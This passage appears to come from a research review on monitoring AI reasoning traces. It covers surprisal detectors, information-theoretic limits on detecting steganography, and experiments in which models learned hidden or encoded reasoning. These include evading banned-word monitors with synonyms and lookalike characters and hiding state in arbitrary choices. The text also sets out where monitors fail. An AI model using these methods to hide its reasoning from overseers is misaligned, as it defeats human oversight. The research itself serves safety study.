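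On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 90 per cent of the problems, but its perplexity was still weak at detecting the mistakes of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that solved 37 per cent, with an AUC of just 0.65. Checking whether the scoring model reached the same answer by itself worked far better, with a mean AUC of 0.90 over the pairs of models that differed clearly in accuracy. Little of the scoring model's ability showed in its average surprisal, probably because wrong working contains nearly the same words as right working.

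When the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge, perplexity could be worse than chance at detecting errors. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had an AUC of 0.42 for detecting Mistral-7B's errors on trivia questions, where the models' accuracies were one percentage point apart. In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the checking model was at least as accurate as the model it checked. A trace monitor is usually less accurate than the model it checks, so it could well be worse at detecting false steps.

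### How a private term becomes predictable

A predictor conditions on the earlier part of the trace, so a strange term becomes less surprising as the target repeats it. Suppose a target uses the made-up word "veltrin" for a partial result. The following scores are hypothetical.

| Use of "veltrin" | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (bits) | 18 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

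With a threshold of 12 bits, only the first use triggers an alarm, and a reviewer who saw that sentence alone might mistake the word for a typo. By the fifth use, the word's surprise is low, even if much of the reasoning now depends on it. Together, the six uses raise the mean surprise of a 1,000-token trace by only 0.03 bits. An honest definition, such as "call this kind of graph a veltrin", could produce almost the same scores, so they don't show whether the term is honest.

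A monitor could list terms that were very surprising at first use and count how often they return. It could also limit the predictor's context, so that a private term would have high surprisal again whenever it returned after a gap. But so would many ordinary names and definitions, and the overseer would need to score the reference traces with the same limit. Yang and colleagues calculated surprisal with both full and limited context while studying which traces make good training material. When Qwen2.5-7B was given only the last few sentences instead of the whole trace so far, mean surprisal rose by 0.6 to 0.75 bits per token for the six target models they compared. Some of that rise must come from lost information about the problem, and some from lost familiarity with the trace's terms.

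Adaptation may be fastest where the predictor knows least. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons for a model's uncertainty. The model may not have learned the right answer, as with "Vänern is the largest lake in", or there may be many reasonable continuations, as with "Vänern is", in which case more knowledge would not settle the choice.

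"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" tests the hypothesis that a model copies an answer from its context more readily when its uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The test adds one of the model's own candidates for the next token to a prompt, repeats the prompt, and measures the entropy of the model's next prediction. The lowest entropy across several candidates predicted better than chance whether a much larger model would be confident about the token. If the same tendency holds in reasoning traces, a false lemma stated early in an unfamiliar proof could soon make the steps that depend on it unsurprising to the small model.

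Ahdritz and colleagues had more success with small classifiers that read the smaller model's activations. Classifiers reading a 7-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the confidence of a 65-billion-parameter one with an AUC above 0.9 on Wikipedia text. Those trained on Wikipedia also reached 0.8 on code. An overseer could use a similar classifier to mark passages where a high surprise score probably reflects gaps in the small model's knowledge. However, the test left out borderline tokens, so results on a whole trace would probably be worse. The classifier is also trained on the larger model's confidence, which is little help on subjects that neither model handles well.

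### How useful a trace is to a weak model

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied the gap between strong and weak models without using surprisal, by measuring how much a strong model's trace helps a weak model solve the same problem. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight reasoning models on three sets of questions: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LSAT (logic puzzles from law school admissions tests).

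To measure transfer utility, researchers took traces that led to correct answers, cut them off at many points, and gave each partial trace to a weak model. The weak model could write up to 1,024 more tokens before it had to answer. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion. Transfer utility is their average accuracy over all the cut-off points. If there were four such points and the weak models scored 20, 40, 60 and 90 per cent, it would be 52.5 per cent. A trace that revealed nothing until its last line would score poorly, even though the weak models could copy the answer from the complete text.

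Transfer utility correlated negatively with the reasoning models' own accuracy (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 per cent, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, with the third-highest accuracy, 70 per cent, and the highest transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as Kimi and ranked third for transfer utility.

The published correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility probably depends on treating the three datasets separately, because comparing the 12 models' overall ranks gives about −0.17. Greater capability does not always mean poorer transfer. Trace length seems to matter more, and its correlation with transfer utility is +0.68. Length does not fully explain the ranking, though. The ranking stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues used other weak models or left out partial traces that already contained the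 answer.

A trace can be predictable to a weak reader without being useful to it. Magistral-Small ranked last for transfer utility, but it had the lowest mean surprisal of 11 models under all five predictors in Yang and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems. A surprisal monitor would therefore have scored its traces as the least unusual. GPT-OSS-120B had low transfer utility and high surprisal, so the two measures agree in some cases.

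Roytburg and colleagues also used weak models as monitors to judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the incorrect traces came from problems that most of the reasoning models had got wrong. A larger model made others by inserting a wrong answer partway through a trace and editing the rest to match. On MATH, transfer utility strongly predicted the monitor's precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong. For Phi-3-Mini, the correlation was +0.90 with inserted errors and +0.87 with natural ones. The monitor also tended to catch more of the errors in traces from models with high transfer utility.

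On LSAT, transfer utility had a correlation of +0.82 with the monitor's precision for inserted errors, but it did not predict how many errors the monitor caught. On GPQA, the correlation with precision fell from +0.77 to −0.09 after adjusting for trace length, and for natural errors the correlation was negative. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to a "domain competence barrier". A weak monitor can recheck arithmetic, but it cannot work out a scientific fact it never learned, however clearly the trace presents it.

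These correlations come from only about a dozen reasoning models, and they do not show that training a model to write more useful traces would make it easier to monitor. But the contrast between MATH and GPQA is what we would expect from the concept-gap argument. A surprisal monitor would probably have the same problem, since its predictor also has to judge unfamiliar facts from the text alone.

### Does a smaller predictor detect more?

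Most evidence about how the scoring model's size affects detection comes from detectors of machine-written text. These usually look for low surprisal, as *Detecting the Machine* (2026) does with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, so the results offer only indirect guidance for a monitor that looks for high surprisal.

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 scoring models on text from 15 generators. The score was the difference between a text's log-likelihood and the average log-likelihood of slightly altered copies. OPT-125M had an AUC of 0.81 for detecting ChatGPT's text, while the much larger OPT-6.7B had an AUC of 0.58. Partly trained models also did better than fully trained ones. The larger models predicted human writing so well that it no longer stood out from machine writing.

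*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that large models could also do well. It used OpenAI's proprietary models as scorers, estimating full probability distributions from the few values OpenAI's API returned. Average AUC rose from 0.92 with Babbage (1.3 billion parameters) to 0.95 with GPT-3.5 and 0.96 with GPT-4. Yet an older pair of open models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B, reached 0.91, well ahead of the newer Llama 3 8B at 0.79 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.75. Babbage did best at false positive rates below 0.1 per cent, the range that matters most when hidden reasoning is rare.

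What a model has learned probably matters more than its size. In *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2, which is smaller and had less varied training data, made detection worse on altered and multilingual text. Newer detection work does not consistently use very small scorers. *SPADE* (2026), for example, tests several existing methods with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly cautions that larger models' surprisal does not necessarily predict human reading times better.

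Ivanova and colleagues tested only one predictor, so their experiment cannot show how predictor size affects the detection of hidden reasoning. Yang and colleagues at least report surprisal for honest mathematics traces under five predictors. The table gives the mean values for three of their target models, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-20B | Magistral-Small | GPT-OSS-20B minus Magistral-Small |
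|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 1.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.87 |

Within each generation of Qwen models, the larger predictor gives lower scores. But Qwen3-4B gives lower scores than the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B. Llama gives the highest scores, although its different tokenizer makes that comparison less exact.

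The gap in the last column is almost the same for the 3-billion-parameter predictor as for the 14-billion-parameter one. If GPT-OSS-20B scored highly because it used mathematics that small predictors had not learned, the stronger predictor should have narrowed the gap. Differences in style or entropy are therefore a more likely explanation, at least on these problems.

### Choosing a predictor

An ideal predictor would understand the target's subject without sharing any of the target's unusual habits. These goals conflict because a model often learns a subject from the same sort of text as the target, or from the target's own output, and can pick up the same habits along with it.

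| Predictor | Knowledge of the subject | Risk of sharing the target's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | Broad, but it may find the style of reasoning traces unfamiliar | Fairly low, unless its training data contain many model-written traces |
| Older model | Weak on recent methods, software and notation | Low, especially if its training ended before related models' traces spread online |
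| Domain-tuned model | Strong in one field | Low with human-written training texts, high with the target's traces |
| Larger model | Usually stronger in every field | Moderate, and high if it comes from the same family |
| Several unrelated models | At least one may know the subject | Low for one family's habits, higher for habits common to most models |
| Draft model | Usually good on the target's ordinary work | Very high if the developer trained it to imitate the target |

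*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models generally detect machine-written text better than base models do. This may not hold for traces, because instruction tuning often uses machine-written examples, which could teach the predictor the habits an overseer wants to notice. Ivanova and colleagues suggest testing a predictor that is not a reasoning model.

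A larger predictor raises fewer false alarms caused by unfamiliar concepts, but it can also fill in more missing steps, so it is better suited to finding encoded reasoning than omitted reasoning. If the predictor is closely related to the target, there is also a risk that the two share habits. In Yang and colleagues' data, mean surprisal was lower under Qwen3-14B than under Llama 3.1 8B by 0.30 for the five Qwen targets and by 0.26 for the other six. This hints at a small advantage for predictors from the target's family, though two predictors are not enough to establish one. Related models can still differ, because separate training runs can drift in different ways.

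*MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024) tested detectors of machine-written text in several languages, and its results give some support for domain tuning. On Russian text, the AUC was 0.68 with Llama-2-7B as the reference model and 0.91 with TowerBase-13B, a related model with better multilingual abilities. TowerBase-13B is also nearly twice as large, so its knowledge of Russian may not explain the whole gain. For traces, an overseer could tune a predictor on textbooks and human solutions, which would teach it the subject without exposing it to the target's style.

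*MOSAIC* also shows the risk of relying on one choice of models. When the Binoculars method used pairs of Falcon models, the best pair had an AUC of 0.97 on GPT-4's text and the worst had 0.29. Dubois and colleagues combined four Llama and Tower models, recalculating the weight of each model's probabilities at every token, and reached 0.96. Adding a model similar to those already in the mixture made almost no difference. The combined models must share a tokenizer, which limits how unrelated they can be.

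A mixture of predictors gives a token high surprisal only when every predictor gives it a low probability. Suppose three predictors give a technical term probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3, or surprisals of 10, 9 and 1.7 bits. An equal mixture gives the term a probability of 0.101, or 3.3 bits. The surprisal of an equal mixture of three models is never more than 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) above the lowest of the three, so one predictor that models the subject well can prevent a false alarm. A predictor that shares the target's private code can also keep that code from being detected, so an overseer should leave models closely related to the target out of the mixture.

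A speculative decoding system has access to both the draft model's distribution, Q, and the target model's distribution, P, whereas an outside predictor has no access to P. The draft model proposes a token x from Q, and the target model accepts it with probability min(1, P(x)/Q(x)). The average acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all tokens. If P is (0.5, 0.5) and Q is (0.9, 0.1), the rate is 0.5 + 0.1, or 60 per cent. The system could also calculate the divergence KL(P‖Q) directly, instead of inferring it from surprisal. In this example, it is 0.74 bits.

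But developers have good reason to train the drafter on the target's latest output, including patterns peculiar to the target, because a higher acceptance rate makes the service faster. A developer could keep an older drafter and run it on a sample of traces, though this would take extra compute. The current drafter's acceptance rate may still be worth monitoring, since that takes little extra work and an unexplained fall on one kind of task would be a reason to inspect those traces.

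Most overseers could sensibly start with two or three models from different developers, including one tuned on human writing in the relevant subject. Nobody has shown that this combination detects hidden reasoning, and its value would depend on whether the extra knowledge removes false alarms faster than true ones.

### An experiment to separate ignorance from anomaly

Researchers could test this with honest traces from an easy subject, such as school algebra, and a hard one, such as graduate topology. In one copy of each trace, they would replace every occurrence of an intermediate result with a private word. In a control copy, they would make a harmless change of the same length in the same places. They would then score both copies with predictors of several sizes. The difference in surprisal between the copies would measure the effect of the private word, since the copies would otherwise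 be identical.

The predictors should come from one family with the same tokenizer and training data, so that size is the main difference. The Pythia models, which Ahdritz and colleagues used, meet this requirement and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but a newer family would suit the hard subject better. Researchers should also test each predictor on questions from both subjects, because size is only a rough guide to knowledge. A third set of traces, with easy algebra in unfamiliar notation, would help distinguish surprise caused by difficult ideas from surprise caused by unfamiliar symbols.

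The table shows one possible outcome, with invented scores in bits per token for the passages around the changes.

| Predictor | Subject | Control copy | Copy with private word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Easy | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Small | Hard | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Large | Easy | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Large | Hard | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The small predictor's score of 3.0 on honest topology reasoning comes mostly from missing concepts, since the larger predictor scores 1.3. The missing concepts also hide most of the private word's effect, which would justify using a larger predictor. If the private word had still changed the small predictor's score by 0.6 in topology, a separate reference distribution for that subject might have been enough.

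If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across traces, about 16 traces per subject would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the small predictor's loss of 0.5 bits at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a loss of 0.1 bits would take about 390 traces per subject.

A second version should test omitted steps. The target model would have to regenerate the rest of the trace after each omission, because simply deleting a step would leave later references to it. The effect of predictor size might then reverse on easy problems, where a large predictor could infer the missing step.

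Roytburg and colleagues' method for inserting errors offers an easier first test. It produces correct and incorrect versions of a trace that differ in length by at most 15 per cent, and they have already applied it to mathematics, logic and science. Scoring both versions with several predictors would show where each predictor stops distinguishing sound steps from unsound ones, although an inserted error is not the same as hidden reasoning.

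## Hidden messages that leave surprisal unchanged

A better predictor can reduce false alarms, but no predictor can detect a message that doesn't change the text's statistics. Cryptographers described this limit long before anyone monitored reasoning traces. The limit applies to steganography but not to encoded reasoning.

### The limit on detection

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a hypothesis test in which an observer must decide whether a text came from C, the distribution of innocent texts, or from S, the distribution of texts that carry a message. In the standard form of the problem, the observer knows both distributions but not the secret key shared by the sender and receiver. Cachin measures security by the KL divergence from C to S, the same kind of quantity as the divergence between target and predictor. A smaller divergence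 means better security, and zero divergence means perfect security.

The divergence limits every possible test on the text. If a test wrongly flags a share α of innocent texts and catches a share p of the texts with a message, then

α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(C‖S)

The left side is the divergence between the test's yes-or-no results for the two kinds of text. It cannot exceed the right side because a test can only discard information about the text. The same is true of a surprisal score, whichever predictor computes it.

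The table shows the highest detection rate that any test could reach with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Divergence for the whole text | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1% |
| 0.01 bits | 2.7% |
| 0.1 bits | 9.8% |
| 1 bit | 53% |

At zero divergence, a test flags texts with a message exactly as often as texts without one, so its AUC is 0.5 no matter how many traces the overseer collects. A small positive divergence becomes easier to detect with more traces, because the divergences of independent texts add up. Ten traces with 0.1 bits of divergence each have a total of 1 bit, so an overseer who judged them as a group could detect the message up to 53 per cent of the time.

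Zero divergence is a stricter condition than unchanged surprisal. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely words according to a hidden binary digit. If the digits behave like fair coin flips, the divergence is zero. If 70 per cent of them are zeros, each choice adds 0.126 bits of divergence, but the mean surprisal stays the same. A surprisal monitor can therefore miss the message, while an overseer who counted the words over 100 choices would find about 70 of one where they expected 50, a difference of four standard deviations.

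### Perfect security and its conditions

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that guarantee perfect security for any distribution of innocent texts. The researchers believe these are the first algorithms to do so, and they tested their approach with GPT-2 as one of the channels.

The guarantee is relative to the distribution that the scheme imitates. Text that perfectly hides a message in GPT-2's writing looks like GPT-2's ordinary writing, so a detector might still recognize it as machine-written. For a trace monitor, the equivalent would be a trace that looks exactly like the target's honest traces, including their usual surprisal.

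As Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a text also cannot carry more hidden bits than the entropy of its distribution, though good schemes come close to this limit. A 1,000-token trace with 1 bit of entropy per token can hide at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters at eight bits each, which is enough for a password or a short instruction.

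Even an imperfect hidden channel can have a small effect on perplexity. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) considers a model altered so that the hidden message determines which of n equally likely groups its preferred token must come from. The paper proves that the altered model's lowest possible perplexity on the original model's top choices is 2^((n − 1)/n), which is below 2 no matter how many bits each token carries. This theoretical minimum measures how well the altered model predicts the original one, so a separate predictor could still assign higher surprisal to the altered model's text.

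Perfectly secure schemes also assume that the sender controls how tokens are selected. A target model normally doesn't, because a separate program samples each token from the model's probabilities. To hide a message in its own trace, the target would have to learn a code that changes those probabilities in the right places. The theory gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a code with zero divergence.

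### The problem of a clean reference

Cachin's test also requires an observer who knows what innocent texts look like. Anwar and colleagues argue that this requirement is circular for reasoning traces. To assemble a set of innocent traces, an overseer must already know which traces are innocent, which is what the set was meant to help with. Using another model's traces may not solve the problem, since normal reasoning differs so much between models and training methods.

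They also argue against assuming that hidden content will look abnormal, because secure steganography can look entirely normal and odd wording like o3's may be harmless.

The circularity does less damage when hidden reasoning is rare. Suppose an overseer sets a threshold at the 99th percentile of 1,000 reference traces, so that ten of them lie above it. If five traces contain a private code and score higher than every uncoded trace, the threshold still falls among the uncoded traces, and the monitor will catch similar coded traces. If 20 contain the code, the threshold falls in the middle of the coded traces, and the monitor will miss about half of similar ones. If the target uses the code in every trace, the monitor will treat it as normal.

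Anwar and colleagues still see a use for statistical methods. They suggest that tests requiring little compute could screen traces first, with more rigorous methods reserved for selected cases. Their own preferred method measures how a trace affects the performance of different models.

Using surprisal to choose traces for the rigorous test is reasonable when the concealment is careless, but it fails as the divergence approaches zero. The flagged traces then contain hidden reasoning no more often than the rest, so the overseer might as well choose at random.

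### Checking a server against its own model

Rinberg and colleagues consider a case where the defender does know the innocent distribution. An attacker controls the server that runs a model and wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies by changing which tokens the server selects. The defender knows what normal output looks like because they have a trusted copy of the model that should have written the replies.

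The defence relies on the way computers generate random choices from a starting number called a seed. A trusted system logs each prompt, reply and seed. A separate machine then runs the same model over a random sample of the replies, using the same seeds, to check which token the server should have selected at each position. The machine can check a whole reply in a single pass, so checking takes less computing time than generating the text.

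In the earlier example, neither "big" nor "large" looks suspicious without the seed, but a defender who has it can tell that the server should have selected "big", so "large" is a mismatch. The seed removes nearly all the entropy from the score, so the check can expose messages that would be perfectly secure against an observer without the seed.

Some tokens from an honest server also fail to match, because servers do not always add numbers in the same order and the rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen. About 2 per cent of the tokens in the experiments could vary in this way, and an attacker could still hide information in them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte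 model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

However, the check cannot detect a code that the model has learned. If training has taught the target model to choose between two words according to a hidden result, the trusted copy does the same. It computes the same result from the same prompt and gives the same word a high probability, so the reply passes. Rinberg and colleagues' defence excludes the corresponding case, in which a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

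They also discuss filtering replies by their perplexity under a model trained on innocent messages. They describe it as a lightweight first defence against crude attempts, such as sending the weights as plain text, but warn that a capable attacker can keep the perplexity low.

Checking the server would still help someone who monitors traces. The check detects any departure from correct operation, so it could reveal faults like the one that apparently turned some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into gibberish. If a strange trace passes the check, the person monitoring can stop suspecting the server and look at the model.

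### How easily models learn to hide reasoning

Schulz and colleagues studied whether models can be deliberately taught to reason steganographically. They gave each model an ordinary request and a small hidden calculation to do at the same time. The model had to record every intermediate result in the surface form of its answer, such as the formatting. In one calculation it kept a running sum, and in another it tracked a ball under one of five cups as the cups changed places.

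The researchers compared this with two easier behaviours. For steganographic messaging, the prompt supplied the values, so the model only had to hide them. For encoded reasoning, the model wrote its intermediate results as unrelated words and had no other request to answer. The researchers switched off the models' usual reasoning traces and had the models hide everything in the answer. Otherwise, a failure might have meant only that models have little control over their traces.

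The first experiments used instructions and worked examples, without any training. Several of the eight models could hide a given message accurately in text that did not look suspicious. When they had to calculate the hidden values themselves, they typically recorded the first few correctly and then did no better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and only wrote them down. On the cups task, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately, although GPT-5.5 did improve with encoded reasoning.

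Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers rewarded Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for recording the right values and reduced the reward if a monitor found the answer suspicious. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. With steganographic reasoning, it recorded only 69 per cent of the values correctly after 760 steps, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Letting the model design its own code did not help.

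In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from answers that already contained the correct hidden values. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95 per cent of the values correctly. A "more than" entry means that the run ended before the model reached that level.

| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, steganographic reasoning | Cups, messaging | Cups, steganographic reasoning |
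|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | More than 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | More than 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | More than 21,000 | 1,900 | More than 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models never needed more than 200 steps to learn encoded reasoning. When they learned steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. They failed to learn it in five of the 11 combinations of model and task, but two of those failures are weak evidence because the researchers stopped training Inkling, and Qwen on the cups task, after only about twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

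The ability can also appear late. On the running sum, Qwen got no nine-value sequence completely right until step 4,300. It got fewer than 10 per cent right until about step 9,500, then passed 90 per cent within roughly 900 more steps. Part of this jump comes from counting only perfect sequences. If a model's chance of getting each value right, independently of the others, rises from 75 to 99 per cent, its share of perfect nine-value sequences rises from 7.5 to 91 per cent. A developer who tests for steganographic reasoning during training should therefore also measure partial success.

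### A task full of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning was much easier in one task, where the model had to try many ways of packing a bag with items of different weights and values, then report the best one. The exact combinations it tried did not matter much, so it could use them to encode hidden information without making its answer worse.

GPT-5.5 used them to track a hidden state with two possible values over 24 steps. It gave the correct final state 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without writing anything down and 50 per cent expected from guessing. None of the other eight models succeeded from instructions and examples alone.

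Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also learned to do this with reinforcement learning, in about 20 steps. That run rewarded every hidden value, which no developer would do by accident. When the researchers rewarded only the final hidden state, the model stayed close to chance. With that same reward, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100 per cent by step 30 and learned to record the intermediate values correctly, even though they weren't rewarded. But the prompt had explained the code, so the model did not have to invent one. Its answers also received a higher suspicion score from the monitor, averaging 5.2 out of 10, compared with 1.2 at the end of the smaller model's run with a reward for every value.

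Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is usually hard because the model has to read the previous hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the visible answer all at once. In the packing task, continuing the visible answer takes almost no work at the points where the model encodes a value. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results. If it is right, a good place to look for hidden reasoning in practice may be the many choices AI agents make that hardly matter, such as variable names in a program.

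The experiments aimed to find the most that models could learn, so they do not show how likely this behaviour is to arise by itself. They may also underestimate the risk, because the strongest models received only instructions and examples, and within each setting the more capable model was the one that learned to reason steganographically. An easier code may also exist that nobody in the study thought of. The tests of existing models date from July 2026, and more capable models could soon give different results.

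### Codes that arise from a penalty

The models in those experiments were told to hide something. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* examines whether models develop a code simply because training penalizes certain words. The reasoning it calls steganographic is closer to encoded reasoning, as noted earlier.

In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved multiplication problems and lost reward if its trace contained the multiplication sign. It began writing "times" instead. The researchers then banned more strings, eventually about 70, but the model kept finding alternatives and finally used a character that looks almost the same as the multiplication sign.

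In the second experiment, the model had to follow a series of coin flips without writing "Heads" or "Tails". In successful runs, it replaced these words with single letters. To check whether it relied on the letters, the researchers began its trace with a fixed letter that was often wrong. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to chance. It stayed at 98 per cent when they supplied the same opening without the letter, so the model was using the letters to work out its answer. In a third experiment, the model learned to replace people's names, and it also replaced names it had never been penalised for using.

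These results show that a penalty on wording can easily change the wording without changing the reasoning. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can hide its reasoning from a capable reader, because the monitor only checked for a fixed list of strings. Even the word "times" could get past it until the researchers added it to the list.

### Which of these codes surprisal might catch

Neither study measured surprisal. Schulz and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to rate how suspicious an answer looked, and the penalty experiments used fixed rules. The table's right-hand column is therefore an inference from how the codes work, which nobody has confirmed on these texts.

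| What the model writes | Likely effect on surprisal |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words that stand for hidden values | High at first, then lower as the words recur |
| An ordinary synonym for a banned word | Little change |
| A rare character that resembles a banned one | High at first, then lower |
| Irregular spacing or capital letters | High at the first few irregularities |
| One of several equally likely options | Little or no change |

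Surprisal probably has the best chance of adding something to an ordinary monitor when messages are hidden in formatting. When Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on texts with irregular spacing or capital letters, it rated 93 to 97 per cent of them as innocent, about the same share as for unaltered text. A model that reads for meaning may ignore an extra space, but a predictor has to give it a probability. If that probability is 0.001, the space has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The monitor would have to score the original trace, because cleaning up the spacing or rewriting the text would remove the signal along with the message.

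A surprisal score would probably be least useful on the packing task, where steganographic reasoning was easiest to learn. Suppose an honest model includes a certain item in half of its attempts, and the hidden value also equals 1 in half of cases. Each choice then has a surprisal of about 1 bit whether or not it carries a hidden value.

Comparing several runs of the target on the same prompt might reveal more. The hidden values in the packing task depend only on the prompt, so a target that used the code correctly would make the same 24 choices each time. If an honest target chose at random, only about one pair of runs in 17 million would agree on all 24 choices. But real models often repeat themselves when they are supposed to choose at random, so an overseer would still need honest runs for comparison. The target could also defeat the test by making its code depend on something that changes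 between runs, such as the wording at the start of its answer.

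## Paraphrasing as a defence and as a test

A trusted model, the paraphraser, rewords the trace while keeping its meaning. This destroys any hidden message that depended on the original wording, even if no detector has found it. It works even against a perfectly secure scheme, because perfect security only prevents readers from detecting the message.

Rewriting can also serve as a test. If a model learns less from rewritten traces than from the originals, the original wording may have carried some of the reasoning.

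### How rewriting removes a message

In the earlier example, a model hides one binary digit by writing either "big" or "large". If the paraphraser always writes "big", or picks one of the two words at random, nobody can recover the digit. If it keeps the original word 75 per cent of the time and otherwise switches to the other, each choice still carries 0.19 bits. At 60 per cent, each choice carries 0.03 bits.

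To remove a message hidden in word choice, a paraphraser has to standardize the wording or vary it at random. If it turned every "big" into "large" and every "large" into "big", the full bit encoded by that choice would remain, because a reader could reverse the swap.

To interrupt steganographic reasoning, the paraphraser has to rewrite each part of the trace before the target continues from it, because the target reads back its own hidden values as it writes. Rewriting the finished trace only keeps those values from later readers.

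A paraphraser that can decode the hidden message might carry it over into the new text, either to help the target model or because it treats the message as part of the meaning, but one that is too weak will lose the argument along with the message. The usual compromise is to use a model from an earlier generation than the target, on the assumption that restating a good argument is easier than producing one.

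Paraphrasing doesn't help with omitted reasoning, because the missing steps aren't in the text. Its effect on encoded reasoning is hard to predict. A paraphraser that can't decode "heron plum 17" may copy it, leaving the code intact, or delete it, removing a step the target model needed.

### A code made of opening sentences

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) first showed that a model could learn to encode its reasoning in innocent-looking wording. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. Each user's biography gave a birth year and stated whether the user liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to add the age to the birth year, recall who won that election and consider whether the user liked the winner. It could not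 do this reliably without writing something down first.

The researchers assigned a bland opening sentence to each of the 18 US presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." The model learned to open with the sentence for the right year and then use it to choose an answer. Its answers matched the user's politics 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when it answered directly.

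Models trained to open with a random sentence from the same list did no better than those that answered directly, so the gain came from the code, not the extra words. In two of the six training runs, however, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

Roger and Greenblatt call this "encoded reasoning", but it fits the earlier definition of steganographic reasoning because the sentences look innocent. The encoding is also easy to disrupt. If a paraphraser turned every opening into "I will think about this", the model would have to choose its answer without the year.

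### Encoder, paraphraser and decoder

Roger and Greenblatt then measured how much hidden information could survive rewriting. They wrote programs to hide and recover the messages, with unlimited calls to language models, because training models to hide as much as possible would have been expensive and might have missed the best codes. The programs were probably better at this than the models of the time could have been trained to be, although a future model might find codes that no person would think of.

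In each trial, an encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and hid the bits in its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits from the paraphrase. GPT-4 compared the answers with a reference answer before and after paraphrasing. The quality check matters because training would tend to eliminate a code that made answers worse, and few people would accept a paraphraser that made them worse.

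The researchers tested two paraphrasers. One reworded the answer, while the other was also given the question and kept only the information relevant to it. The questions were 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 mathematics problems from the AQUA-RAT dataset.

The table lists the six hiding schemes. The first two are adapted from watermarking, which marks a model's text so that people can identify its source.

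| Scheme | How it hides the message | Message length | Left after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-shifting watermark | The message determines which tokens the model favours slightly | Varied | At most 1 bit |
| Balanced marking | As above, with the tokens in groups of similar total probability | Varied | At most 1 bit |
| Age | The answer opens with the AI's supposed age, from 0 to 63 | 6 bits | At most 1 bit |
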